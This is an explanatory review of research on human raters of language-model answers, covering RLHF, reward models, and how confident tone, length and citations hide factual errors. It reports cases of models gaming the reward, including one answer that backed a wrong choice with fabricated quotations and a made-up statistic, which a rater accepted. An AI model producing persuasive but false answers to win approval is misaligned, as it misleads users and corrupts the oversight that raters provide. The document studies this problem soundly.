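# Non-expert raters misled by fluent, confident but wrong model answers

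## What does it mean for a rater to be misled by a wrong answer?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, write fluent prose whether or not the content is right. Developers ask human raters to judge the answers and use these judgments to compare models and train new ones. A wrong answer misleads a rater when the rater accepts it because it looks right. If developers then use that judgment in training, the next model may learn to produce more of whatever persuaded the rater.

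*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) includes one such case. A rater had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long article. The question was whether redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read, could improve the publications or bring publishers more money. The model wrongly chose the second option and supported it with what looked like quotations, including researchers' names, dates and an estimate that open access would add $16 billion a year to the US economy. Wen and colleagues class this evidence as fabricated, and even if it were real, a gain to the national economy has no bearing on publishers' income. The rater accepted the answer and commented, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

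### Who the raters are and how they work

Some raters are crowd workers, who do short paid tasks through a website. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) recruited raters on one such site, Prolific. They required native English and a spotless record on earlier tasks, but neither requirement tests whether a rater knows the subject of the answers.

Other raters are contractors who stay with a project for weeks or months. OpenAI hired about 40 of them for the work that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. It screened them on how well they spotted sensitive text, replied to delicate prompts and matched the researchers' own rankings, but not on their knowledge of medicine, law or any other field. The contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, marked answers from 1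 to 7 for overall quality, and ticked eleven yes/no boxes, including one for "hallucination", meaning made-up content. When they labelled training data, their instructions put helpfulness above truthfulness. OpenAI reversed that order only for its final evaluations. So a contractor labelling training data might knowingly prefer a helpful answer with an error in it, and the record would look the same as if the answer had misled them.

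Companies also recruit people with degrees. The Spinoff's *I spent 18 months training generative AI* (2025) is an anonymous account by someone who answered an advertisement for postgraduates and learned to rate answers on accuracy, instruction following, writing style and safety. But a degree helps only if it matches the question. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that in December 2024 Google stopped letting contract raters skip prompts outside their expertise and told them to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand". Google replied that the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms, and that a rater without the expertise can still comment on things like formatting. That is true, but a rating of the formatting doesn't show whether the answer is correct.

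Some raters are unpaid users. Visitors to the public site LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, see two answers side by side and pick the one they think is better, according to The Decoder. AI companies cite the resulting rankings to advertise their models.

Nearly all raters are short of time. The union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. They found that 69% had to meet an average time per task, and more than half of those workers felt the time was often too short to do the task accurately. One described having five minutes to read, grade and comment on an essay-length text. The survey spread through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may be over-represented, but the findings fit earlier reporting. Raters of Bard, Google's chatbot before Gemini, sometimes had as little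 as three minutes per answer, according to the Bloomberg investigation retold in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. Skilled contractors can get much longer. The Spinoff writer at first had up to three hours for the larger tasks, which included writing prompts and ideal replies. Wen and colleagues give one minute as an example for voters on public sites.

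### From a rating to a trained model

Each judgment produces either a preference label, which records which of two answers the rater judged better, or a score for one answer. Ouyang and colleagues used such labels to train a new model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps.

1. Contractors write good answers by hand, and developers train the model to imitate them.
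2. Contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four gives six pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36. On these pairs the developers train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.
3. The first model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty limits how far it can drift from its starting point.

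The third step used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so raters could influence the model only through the reward model's score.

That number has a definite meaning. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to one prompt, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the labels as well as possible. The formula has no term for whether A is true, so truth affects the score only to the extent that raters notice and reward it. A win based on invented statistics counts as much as any other.

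This is why Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities. The first is true correctness, which is what the developer wants. In practice the nearest thing to it is a gold label, the best available verdict on an answer, which typically comes from experts with no time limit. For the question about journals, three to five people with no time limit had decided which option was right. The second quantity is the verdict of one rater who has a few minutes and takes the usual human shortcuts. The third is the reward model's score, an approximation of that rater's verdict that developers can compute millions of times.

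A model's score can differ from a rater's verdict on its output, and that verdict can itself be wrong. Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises the score without making the model better at the intended task. In an early case that Wen and colleagues cite, a summarising model learned to do well on an automatic measure of text overlap but produced summaries that people could barely read. Anyone who looked at one could see the problem and reject it. An error that also gets past the rater is worse, because developers usually guard against errors by reading a few outputs themselves, and they may accept this one for the same reasons the rater did.

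### Counting the mistakes

If raters accept or reject each answer in a set, and every answer has a gold label, each answer falls into one of four cells.

| | Answer is correct | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rater accepts | a: rightly accepted | b: wrongly accepted |
| Rater rejects | c: wrongly rejected | d: caught |

The approval rate is the share of all answers that raters accept. The false-acceptance rate, which Wen and colleagues call the human false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that raters accept. The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that they reject, so the false-acceptance and detection rates add up to 100% when measured on the same answers. In work on code, the detection rate may instead be the share of known bugs that reviewers find.

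In an invented example, a model gives 100 answers, 50 of them wrong. Raters accept 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The developer then trains the model further, which makes it more convincing but no more accurate. Raters now accept 65% of the wrong answers and still accept 80% of the correct ones.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Correct answers accepted | 40 | 40 |
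| Wrong answers accepted | 20 | 32.5 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 72.5% |
| False-acceptance rate | 40% | 65% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 35% |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 33% | 45% |

Approval has risen by 12.5 points, but accuracy has not changed. A user who relies on accepted answers is now worse off, because nearly half of them are wrong, up from a third. The developer may see only the approval rate, which could have risen by the same amount through real progress. If raters had stayed as careful as they were at the start, an approval rate of 72.5% would have meant that about 81 of the 100 answers were correct. Distinguishing these two situations requires gold labels, which is why Wen and colleagues needed them to measure raters' errors before and after RLHF.

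Agreement between raters doesn't show that they judged an answer correctly, because the same invented statistic can mislead them both. OpenAI's training contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high for such a complex task, but that figure doesn't measure how often they were misled.

A high false-acceptance rate does not by itself show that polish misled the raters. A rater who accepts everything has a rate of 100%, and one who tosses a coin has a rate of about 50%, however the answers read. The raters in the example accepted no more of the correct answers than before, so they had not simply become more lenient. Better evidence comes from an experiment that keeps the errors fixed and changes only a surface feature. A surface feature is a property that a reader can see without checking the content, such as length, tone, layout or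 citations. If raters then accept more of the wrong answers, the change in that feature caused the increase.

### Why a preference can hide an error

Most preference labels are collected without asking raters whether an answer is correct. Surge AI, which sells human rating services and so has an interest in faulting free public votes, describes a vote on LMArena about cake pans. One answer claimed that a 9-inch round pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, and the other correctly explained that they differ. The voter chose the first, although the round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. Surge AI thinks the voter chose it because it looked more confident, but that is a guess. LMArena had asked only which answer was better, and a person can decide that by impression. Someone asked whether the two pans are the same size would have to calculate their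 areas or admit to not knowing.

Raters also pick a winner when both answers are wrong. If half of all answers are wrong and errors are independent, a quarter of all pairs contain two wrong answers. The share will be higher on hard questions, where attempts tend to fail together. The label records which answer won, and the reward model is trained on it like any other label.

Even when a question has one right answer, a single overall rating mixes truth with clarity, completeness and tone, so an error may lower the rating less than it should. Hosking and colleagues tried to measure this by asking one group of crowd workers to rate news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, by whatever standard they liked. A second group checked the same texts for ten types of error. The researchers then calculated how much each type lowered the overall score. Refusals to answer lowered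 it the most. Factual errors, and statements that distorted the information in the request, lowered it much less. Part of this gap may come from the method, because crowd workers also marked the errors. If they missed factual errors or marked ones that were not there, the calculated effect would tend to be too small. Either way, someone who sees only the overall score learns little about whether the text is accurate.

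An obvious remedy is to ask raters about accuracy separately, as OpenAI did in part of its evaluation of WebGPT, a model that searched the web before answering. In the instructions printed in *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI asked raters which answer was more accurate, which was easier to follow and which was more useful overall. It also told them to use a search engine to check any claim that was not obvious, and warned them that answers might contain subtle errors or fabrications.

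However, asking about each criterion separately does not guarantee that raters will judge it separately. As a check on attention, Hosking and colleagues showed raters some answers that belonged to a different prompt. Raters reported more factual errors in these answers, even though the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that people form a quick opinion of the whole answer, which then affects how they judge the details. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes a similar influence of one criterion on another, with scores that stayed mostly positive even for contradictory or outdated content. Familiar names of countries and institutions could make an answer seem to be about the right events when the connections between them were wrong. Raters in Hosking and colleagues' study also agreed least about facts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement,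 they reached 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal, which is easy to see, and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error, which takes work to check.

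## Do tone, length and layout change how correct an answer seems?

If crowd workers disagree about facts because of random mistakes, those mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of labels. Mistakes that depend on an answer's style remain, because they push most raters in the same direction. Hosking and colleagues ran a second study to test whether tone has this effect.

### Tone

Five models did the same kinds of writing task as in the first study. For most answers, the researchers gave the model an extra instruction that raters never saw. One was to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Others were to sound cautious and uncertain, to use simple words suited to a child, or to use the long words and technical terms of an expert.

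Crowd workers produced 7,200 annotations of 1,500 answers. As before, separate groups rated quality and marked errors, while a third group rated how assertive and how complex the language was. The workers who marked errors had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

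The authors then checked 300 examples for each kind of error, and their verdicts stand in for gold labels. This is how often each side found a factual error, leaving out answers in which the model refused the request:

| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
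| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowd workers reported far fewer errors than the authors in every condition, but the gap depended on tone. For every 100 errors the authors found in cautious answers, crowd workers reported about 57. They reported 21 for answers with no added instruction and 9 for authoritative ones. The crowd workers judged more answers than the authors did and may have marked different ones, so these figures are not detection rates. Still, crowd workers found the fewest factual errors in the authoritative answers, even though the authors found about twice as many there as in the cautious ones.

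Crowd workers reported about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones, but complex language did seem to hide repetition. The authors found repetition in 15.2% of the complex answers, while crowd workers found it in 3.2%. For authoritative answers, the figures were 10.5% and 1.2%. Workers don't need outside knowledge to spot repetition, so those who missed it were probably reading less closely, rather than failing to look something up.

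The figures are rough because dividing 300 examples among five conditions leaves only about 60 for each. The difference between 24.6% and 20.3% is therefore two or three answers, which is weak evidence that an authoritative tone hides more errors than a neutral one. The contrast between authoritative and cautious answers is much larger. The "experts" were also the people who had predicted the result, and they could recognise the tone of an answer as they marked it.

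A bigger problem is that the hidden instructions changed more than the tone. The cautious one raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. When asked how to make sloe gin, Cohere's Command 52B model gave a recipe straight away under the authoritative instruction, but under the cautious one it wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater may prefer the first response simply because it answers the question.

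*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) separated tone from content more cleanly by keeping the model's answer fixed and changing only the explanation. Each of the 179 participants saw 40 exam or trivia questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The explanations opened with a statement that the model was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and they came in three lengths. Each question appeared about equally often in each style, so the wording gave no clue to whether the answer was correct.

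Participants' confidence rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure". The researchers calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a real difference versus no difference. It exceeded 100 for all three models they used, and a value above 10 usually counts as strong evidence.

Some of the explanations still differed in content. In one question, two carts collide and stick together, and the model correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. A long explanation in the unsure style said that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. But the shortest versions gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

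Confidence was a weak guide to correctness when people read the models' usual explanations, so they had little reason to trust a confident answer more. Steyvers and colleagues tested this with another 122 participants, using a measure called the area under the curve (AUC). It gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Participants reading the usual explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the probabilities the models assigned to their answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The usual explanations therefore conveyed little of the models' useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong.

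### What a quality score picks up

If a confident tone hides errors, it should also raise the overall scores that developers use for training. In the tone study by Hosking and colleagues, quality scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. This doesn't show that tone raised the scores. Better answers may sound more assertive because they address the request directly, or raters may call an answer assertive because they already think it is good.

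Authoritative and complex answers, produced with hidden instructions, got slightly higher quality scores than answers with no added instruction, and cautious answers got the lowest. This is some evidence about cause, but the instructions also changed content, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from tone.

In the first study, which covered 900 texts, including some written by people, factual errors lowered the overall score much less than refusals did. That result comes from a regression, a formula that predicts each text's score from the errors that crowd workers marked in it:

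predicted score = b − w₁e₁ − w₂e₂ − … − w₁₀e₁₀

Each e is 1 if the text has that type of error and 0 if it doesn't. Each w is the number of points that type of error takes off the score, and b is the predicted score of a text with no marked errors. The researchers used a version called Lasso, which chooses weights that keep the squared prediction errors small but penalizes large weights. The penalty sets a weight to zero unless the weight improves the predictions enough to offset it.

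Six of the ten types kept a weight above zero. The other four were the rarest, each occurring in less than 1% of texts, so their zero weights don't show that raters would ignore harmful or ungrammatical text. Leaving out any one type made little difference to the other weights.

Missed errors alone would not explain much of the small weight for factual errors in crowd workers' ratings. Suppose 20 of 100 texts contain a factual error, every such error lowers quality by the same amount, and workers mark only 4 of the 20. The other 16 are then grouped with the 80 error-free texts and lower that group's average by 16/96, or a sixth, of the true penalty. The regression would still find the remaining five-sixths. Marking errors where there are none could shrink the weight much more, but the published error rates don't show how often workers did this.

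Raters reported more factual errors in answers to the wrong prompt, which shows that they sometimes mark errors that aren't there. Nearly all of them were paying attention, since they gave the mismatched answer the lower score more than 97% of the time. They also reported more self-contradictions in these answers, but about as much repetition, refusal and bad formatting as in the others. A bad impression seems to make raters report false errors, and they also seem to miss real errors when an answer sounds authoritative.

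Hosking and colleagues also found that, at equal quality scores, Llama 2 13B sounded more assertive than the other models and Command 52B sounded less assertive. Meta had trained Llama 2 with RLHF on a large amount of preference data, which may have increased its assertiveness more than its quality. However, the models also differed in size and training data, and Cohere had used preference scores to train Command too, though by another method. The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

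### Length and grammar

For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each of 40 general questions, varying their length and the errors they contained. Some answers were correct, some had invented names or wrong numbers, and some had major errors. Others were factually correct but had spelling or grammatical mistakes. Each kind came in versions of about 100 words and about 50 words. Wu and Aji checked the answers by hand and edited those that did not follow the instructions.

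The major errors were obvious. For example, one answer about dealing with stress recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day and taking up "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

Wu and Aji had 377 US crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for short paid tasks, compare the answers in pairs. The workers had to wait at least 20 seconds before choosing an answer or declaring a tie. Wu and Aji also recruited 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries to judge a sample of 200 of the 5,280 pairs. They call this second group experts, but its members were not domain experts, and the questions needed no specialist knowledge.

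The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, a rating system from chess. Every version starts at 1000 and gains or loses points with each comparison. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one version will beat the other, counting a tie as half a win. A version with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64% of the time. Reward models use the same formula, except that one point of reward counts as much as about 174 Elo points.

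| Version | Crowd workers | People with master's degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error, long | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct facts, poor grammar, long | 1015 | 1108 |

Crowd workers took off 121 points when a correct answer was cut to half its length, but only 66 when about three major errors were added to a long one, so a long answer with major errors would be expected to beat a short correct one 58% of the time. The graduates took off 133 points for the shorter length and 270 for the major errors, so the short correct answer would be expected to win 69% of the time. But they too rated a long answer with one minor error above a short correct one.

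The paper's abstract claims that answers with factual errors were also rated above those with grammatical mistakes. For major errors, the crowd workers' ratings hardly support this, because a lead of ten points means winning only 51% of the time. The graduates strongly preferred the version with poor grammar and correct facts, by 216 points, though their ratings are less precise because some versions appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons.

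Preferring longer answers isn't necessarily a mistake, because 100 words can contain more useful advice than 50. To separate usefulness from truth, Wu and Aji repeated the comparisons and asked about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy alone, crowd workers still rated long correct answers 93 points above short correct ones, and graduates rated them 140 points above, although neither set of answers had planted errors. Crowd workers barely distinguished short answers with major errors from short correct ones on accuracy, rating them 955 and 963 respectively.

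GPT-4 wrote the long and short versions separately, so they could differ in more than length. Steyvers and colleagues kept the model's answer the same and changed only the explanation. The median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 for short ones. The shortest versions had about nine words, enough to state the answer and how sure the model was.

Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones (Bayes factor 25), and least confident in answers with no explanation (Bayes factor above 100). But longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data were about four times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one.

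Participants' own answers show that they had little basis for judging the model's. On the multiple-choice questions, they could choose a different answer from the model's, but they kept the same one 82% of the time. When they switched, they were right only 33% of the time, while the model's original answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. They were told not to look up answers to the trivia questions, and a rater with time to check sources might do better. The researchers also warn that the results may not apply to longer, open-ended questions.

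Hosking and colleagues found a similar preference for longer answers, until repetition became a problem. This is only a correlation, because the longer answers came from different prompts and models. Together, the two experiments are stronger evidence that length itself affects how accurate an answer seems.

### References and layout

References can help readers check an answer, but many readers trust references without opening them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested this with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read AI-generated search results on nine questions, including gun control and how often adults need vaccines, and rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy the information was. Some participants saw no reference links, while others saw links that the researchers had randomly made either valid or faulty, with invented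 sources or broken links.

Adding references to an answer raised people's trust in it and their willingness to share it with a friend. Faulty references raised both as much as valid ones did. The increase was larger among people with less education.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) got a more mixed result in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. They let 303 people ask ten questions each and showed them GPT-4's answers with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw relevant web links, while others saw links taken at random from other people's questions. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants trusted answers with citations more than those without, but five citations did not increase trust more than one. They trusted answers with random citations less than those with relevant ones.

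The difference between the studies may come from how easy the bad references were to recognise. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants could hover over a citation and see a web address unrelated to the question, but they hovered over citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them. When they checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, close to the 7.73 for answers without citations. However, people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check, so checking did not necessarily cause the lower trust.

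Adding citations also had a small effect. The published test statistics imply that the number of citations accounts for less than 1% of the variation in trust ratings. The test treated all ten ratings from each person as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers also didn't record which of GPT-4's answers were wrong, so the experiment shows an effect on trust rather than on the false-acceptance rate.

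Li and Aral also tested one visual feature, coloured highlighting that marks how certain the model is. It lowered trust whether it showed high or low certainty. This seems to conflict with the finding that people were more confident in explanations starting with "I am sure". But participants who saw green highlighting for high certainty also saw orange for low certainty, so the colours may have drawn attention to possible mistakes even when they marked high certainty.

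Highlighting differs greatly from the headings, bullet points and bold type of a typical chatbot answer. None of these experiments changed that kind of layout while keeping the words the same, so they don't show whether tidy formatting makes an error harder to notice. The evidence for complex language is also weak. Complex language correlates with quality scores, but the instruction to use it also changed the content and had little effect on how many factual errors crowd workers reported. The evidence is stronger for confident wording, longer explanations and added references, because researchers assigned them at random and measured a change in confidence or trust.

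### Preferred advice and accurate judgments

A style that people like could still be harmless if it also helped them judge correctly. *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) compared preference with accuracy by asking 98 people to judge 40 factual claims as true or false. After a first guess, participants could request advice and change their answer before finding out whether they were right. The researchers wrote the advice by hand in eight styles, using five claims for each, and presented it as coming from advisers with animal pictures. Participants ranked the advisers at the end.

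Participants answered 56% of the claims correctly before advice and 72% after it. Their favourite style of advice, which the researchers call Alternative Framing, added plausible detail that drew attention away from the main point. For the claim that nitrogen was discovered in 1772, the advice said that Daniel Rutherford called it "noxious air" that year and found that it didn't support combustion, but left out that he had discovered it. One participant praised the style for giving "facts and context" in a quick format. Yet accuracy rose by only about 10 percentage points with this advice, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

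Plain statements of the key evidence clearly improved accuracy, but participants ranked them only in the middle for preference. Step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by about 22 points and ranked about the same. The paper is inconsistent about which of these two styles helped most. Advice with deliberate absurdities, such as noble gases "maintaining high-class stature", raised accuracy by about 18 points, although participants did not rank it highly.

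The experiment does not show that style caused these differences. Each claim appeared with only one style, so some styles may have had easier claims. Several styles also left out or distorted information instead of just presenting it differently. And 26 of the 40 claims were false, so someone who always answered "false" would have scored 65%, better than the participants' first guesses. Advice that made people suspicious could have raised their scores without helping them tell true claims from false ones. For these reasons, Sabouri and colleagues claim only associations.

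Confidence did not closely follow either preference or accuracy. It rose after advice in all eight styles, including one that used probing questions and did not improve accuracy.

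## How do people judge long answers to questions they cannot check themselves?

A true-or-false claim has one right answer, so researchers can easily check whether a rater judged it correctly. But many questions people ask chatbots need a paragraph or more of explanation, such as why boats are usually white or how a loudspeaker can play several notes at once. Researchers call answering them "long-form question answering". Many of their test questions come from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations and vote for the replies they like.

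### Why there is no answer key

A question that needs a long answer can have many good ones. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) used ELI5 questions with about 12 human answers each, and found that comparing a model's answer with these is a poor way to judge its quality. The comparison used ROUGE-L, a score that rises with the number of words two texts share in the same order. Repeating the question five times scored 20.0, more than two published systems. The paper's own system scored 24.4, while the longest human answer to each question scored 21.2 against the other human answers. Yet when people compared the system's answers with the human ones, they preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%.

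Developers need people to judge long answers, but each answer makes many claims, any of which could be wrong. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If exactly one is wrong, a rater who checks two claims at random has a one in five chance of finding it. Checking all ten at two minutes each takes 20 minutes, and comparing two such answers takes 40.

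### What a rater can verify

Krishna and colleagues asked 20 volunteers, mostly graduate students in computer science, to judge answers on subjects such as history, politics and biology. For each question, the volunteers saw two answers without sources and chose the one that answered it better. If they had time, they also chose the more coherent answer and the more factually correct one. They could check claims by searching the web, preferably Wikipedia, but they reported spending only about two minutes on each pair. The system's answers averaged 187 words, so reading two of them at 240 words a minute would take about a minute and a half, leaving about half a minute for checking.

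In interviews afterwards, the volunteers said that they found it hard to judge correctness on unfamiliar topics, and that domain experts would do it better. They also found long answers hard to judge, especially when one part was right and the rest was repetitive or contradictory.

The volunteers could still recognise a bad answer. When they judged factual correctness, they chose the human answer at least 72% of the time and the system's at most 6%. But spotting the system's mistakes often required no specialist knowledge. Its answer about white boats claimed that many have "an airbreathing function" that helps them stay afloat, which is useful "if you're a pirate". The volunteers also noticed that one of two fluent answers would eventually drift off topic, a clue that raters lose when a model stays on topic.

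The volunteers could not see whether an answer rested on a source. Krishna and colleagues had built their system to find relevant Wikipedia paragraphs and draw on them. When they replaced these with random paragraphs, the volunteers preferred the answers written with relevant paragraphs 40% of the time and those written with random ones 33% of the time. With a setting that made the wording more varied, the volunteers slightly preferred the answers written with random paragraphs. They may have been right to see little difference, because an analysis of shared words suggests that the system did not use the paragraphs it was given.

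In *WebGPT*, OpenAI gave raters sources to check. The model saved extracts from the web pages it read and cited them in its answers. OpenAI removed these references before asking people to compare the answers with Reddit posts. Those people received the instructions described earlier to use a search engine. The 56 contractors who supplied the training data followed a longer procedure, and most had a degree.

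A contractor read one answer with its references, rated how trustworthy the references were, and marked each claim for relevance and support. After doing the same for the second answer, the contractor compared the two on points such as coherence and unsupported information, then gave an overall verdict. Each comparison took about ten minutes, five times as long as the volunteers spent.

OpenAI asked the contractors whether each claim was common knowledge or supported by a reliable reference, because it thought judging whether the claim was true would be too difficult and subjective. This question is easier to answer and should produce more consistent labels, but a false claim can still pass. In one answer, WebGPT relied on a bad source to state that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought". The trustworthiness ratings should catch cases like this, but only if the contractor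 recognises that the source is unreliable.

The extracts also don't show what the model left out. OpenAI warns that its procedure encourages a model to choose references that raters will find convincing, even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Contractors also had trouble spotting subtle made-up details, so OpenAI did not directly test whether WebGPT produced fewer of them than GPT-3, the model it was built from.

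OpenAI trained the reward model only on the contractors' overall verdict for each comparison, because adding some of their other ratings did not make the model much more accurate. For most of the project, contractors had to complete every step in only 10% of comparisons, and only the verdict was required in the rest. The instructions put unsupported information first among the criteria for the verdict, but contractors could use their own judgment.

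### What experts look for

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, gave the same kind of comparison to people who knew the subject. After a paid trial with 35 candidates, they hired 13 freelancers, each with at least a bachelor's degree in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, technology or history. The experts compared a popular Reddit answer with one from GPT-3 on 75 questions, and a Reddit answer with a lower-voted one on another 65. They made 260 judgments on these 140 pairs. They received $3.25 per question and reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each.

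The experts also wrote a paragraph explaining each choice. One question asked whether the body absorbs all blood clots. A Reddit user with a clotting disorder replied that blood thinners make clots dissolve faster, but the expert pointed out that thinners cannot break down clots. A rater without medical knowledge might well have believed the patient.

Even so, experts often disagreed about which answer was better. In the four fields with more than one expert, Xu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that people would reach by chance:

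κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. If each answer is equally likely to win, two experts choosing at random will agree half the time. On that assumption, two experts agreed on 70% of questions in economics, which had the lowest kappa (0.40), and on 82.5% in history, which had the highest (0.65).

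Some of these disagreements came from different priorities. Two physics experts compared explanations of how a speaker produces several frequencies at once. One explanation used an analogy with ocean waves. The first expert rejected it as inaccurate because ocean waves vibrate across their direction of travel, while sound waves vibrate along it. The second preferred it because it was easy to picture. A reward model trained on the second expert's label would learn to favour an answer that the first considered less accurate.

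Xu and colleagues compared 50 explanations written by their experts with 50 written by WebGPT's contractors, each for a choice between a model's answer and a human one. The experts mentioned factuality 36 times and the contractors 20 times. Completeness decided the choice 12 times for experts and 6 times for contractors. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups.

This fits the idea that people who don't know a subject judge what they can see, but there are other possible explanations. The two groups judged different questions and different models. The crowd workers' comments were optional and averaged 46 words, while the experts' averaged 174, which left more room to mention errors. The experts were also asked specifically about factual errors and about parts of the question an answer had missed. In samples of 50, the difference between 12 and 6 could easily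 be due to chance.

The crowd workers cited conciseness and specific detail as deciding factors far more often than the experts did. One chose an answer because it was "much more concise" and called the other "overly detailed". This complicates the claim that raters always prefer longer answers. Xu and colleagues found that the longer answer won 68% of the experts' comparisons, but only 57% of the crowd workers' comparisons between two model answers and 52% of those between a model's answer and a human one. When crowd workers judged which answer was more coherent, they chose the shorter one 62% of the time.

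Experts may have chosen the longer answer more often because they wanted a complete one, which takes more words. One expert, for example, compared two explanations of why people go bald on top but keep the hair at the sides, and preferred GPT-3's because it gave both hormonal and environmental causes, while the Reddit answer offered only one theory. But GPT-3's environmental cause was that the top of the head gets more sun, which is not an established cause of this kind of baldness. The expert even noted that 95% of cases are hereditary. The expert may therefore have given the answer credit for a claim that should have counted against it.

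### Marking each error

Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) had experts highlight each problem in the text, because an overall choice doesn't show which sentences an expert thought were wrong. Their dataset, HaluQuestQA, covers 698 questions from the same seven fields, each with a highly voted Reddit answer and one from GPT-4. For each field, three people with a relevant degree marked factual errors, irrelevant material, missing information, unhelpful references or examples, and false assumptions in the question itself. In total, they marked about 1,800 passages and explained what was wrong with them.

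For example, a Reddit user wrote that some countries cannot build nuclear weapons because uranium is fairly rare and a bomb needs a very rare form of it. The expert marked the first claim as false because uranium is not a rare element. The explanation depends only on the second claim, which is correct.

Sachdeva and colleagues scored each answer's factuality as the share of its sentences in which experts marked no factual error, and scored relevance and completeness the same way. Both the human and the GPT-4 answers scored well on factuality and relevance, but poorly on completeness and references. GPT-4 sometimes invented web links. No gold labels exist for these answers, so a high factuality score could also mean that the experts missed some errors. The method also gives every sentence equal weight, so an answer with one dangerous mistake in ten sentences still scores 90% for factuality.

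Experts preferred GPT-4's answer 81% of the time. The table compares these results with the earlier ones for GPT-3. Sachdeva and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters always agree.

| Field | Preferred GPT-3 to a human answer | Agreement (kappa) | Preferred GPT-4 to a human answer | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
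| Biology | 53% | 0.52 | 75% | 0.36 |
| Physics | 65% | 0.50 | 67% | 0.01 |
| Chemistry | 50% | one expert | 78% | 0.20 |
| Economics | 90% | 0.40 | 86% | 0.31 |
| Law | 90% | one expert | 84% | 0.59 |
| Technology | 60% | one expert | 84% | 0.53 |
| History | 24% | 0.65 | 91% | 0.52 |

The largest change was in history, where experts usually rejected GPT-3's answers but nearly always preferred GPT-4's. The questions and experts also differed, so the newer model may not explain all of the change. In physics, experts agreed with each other about as often as they would have by chance, although Sachdeva and colleagues measured agreement on only about 15% of the data, which was roughly 14 questions in physics.

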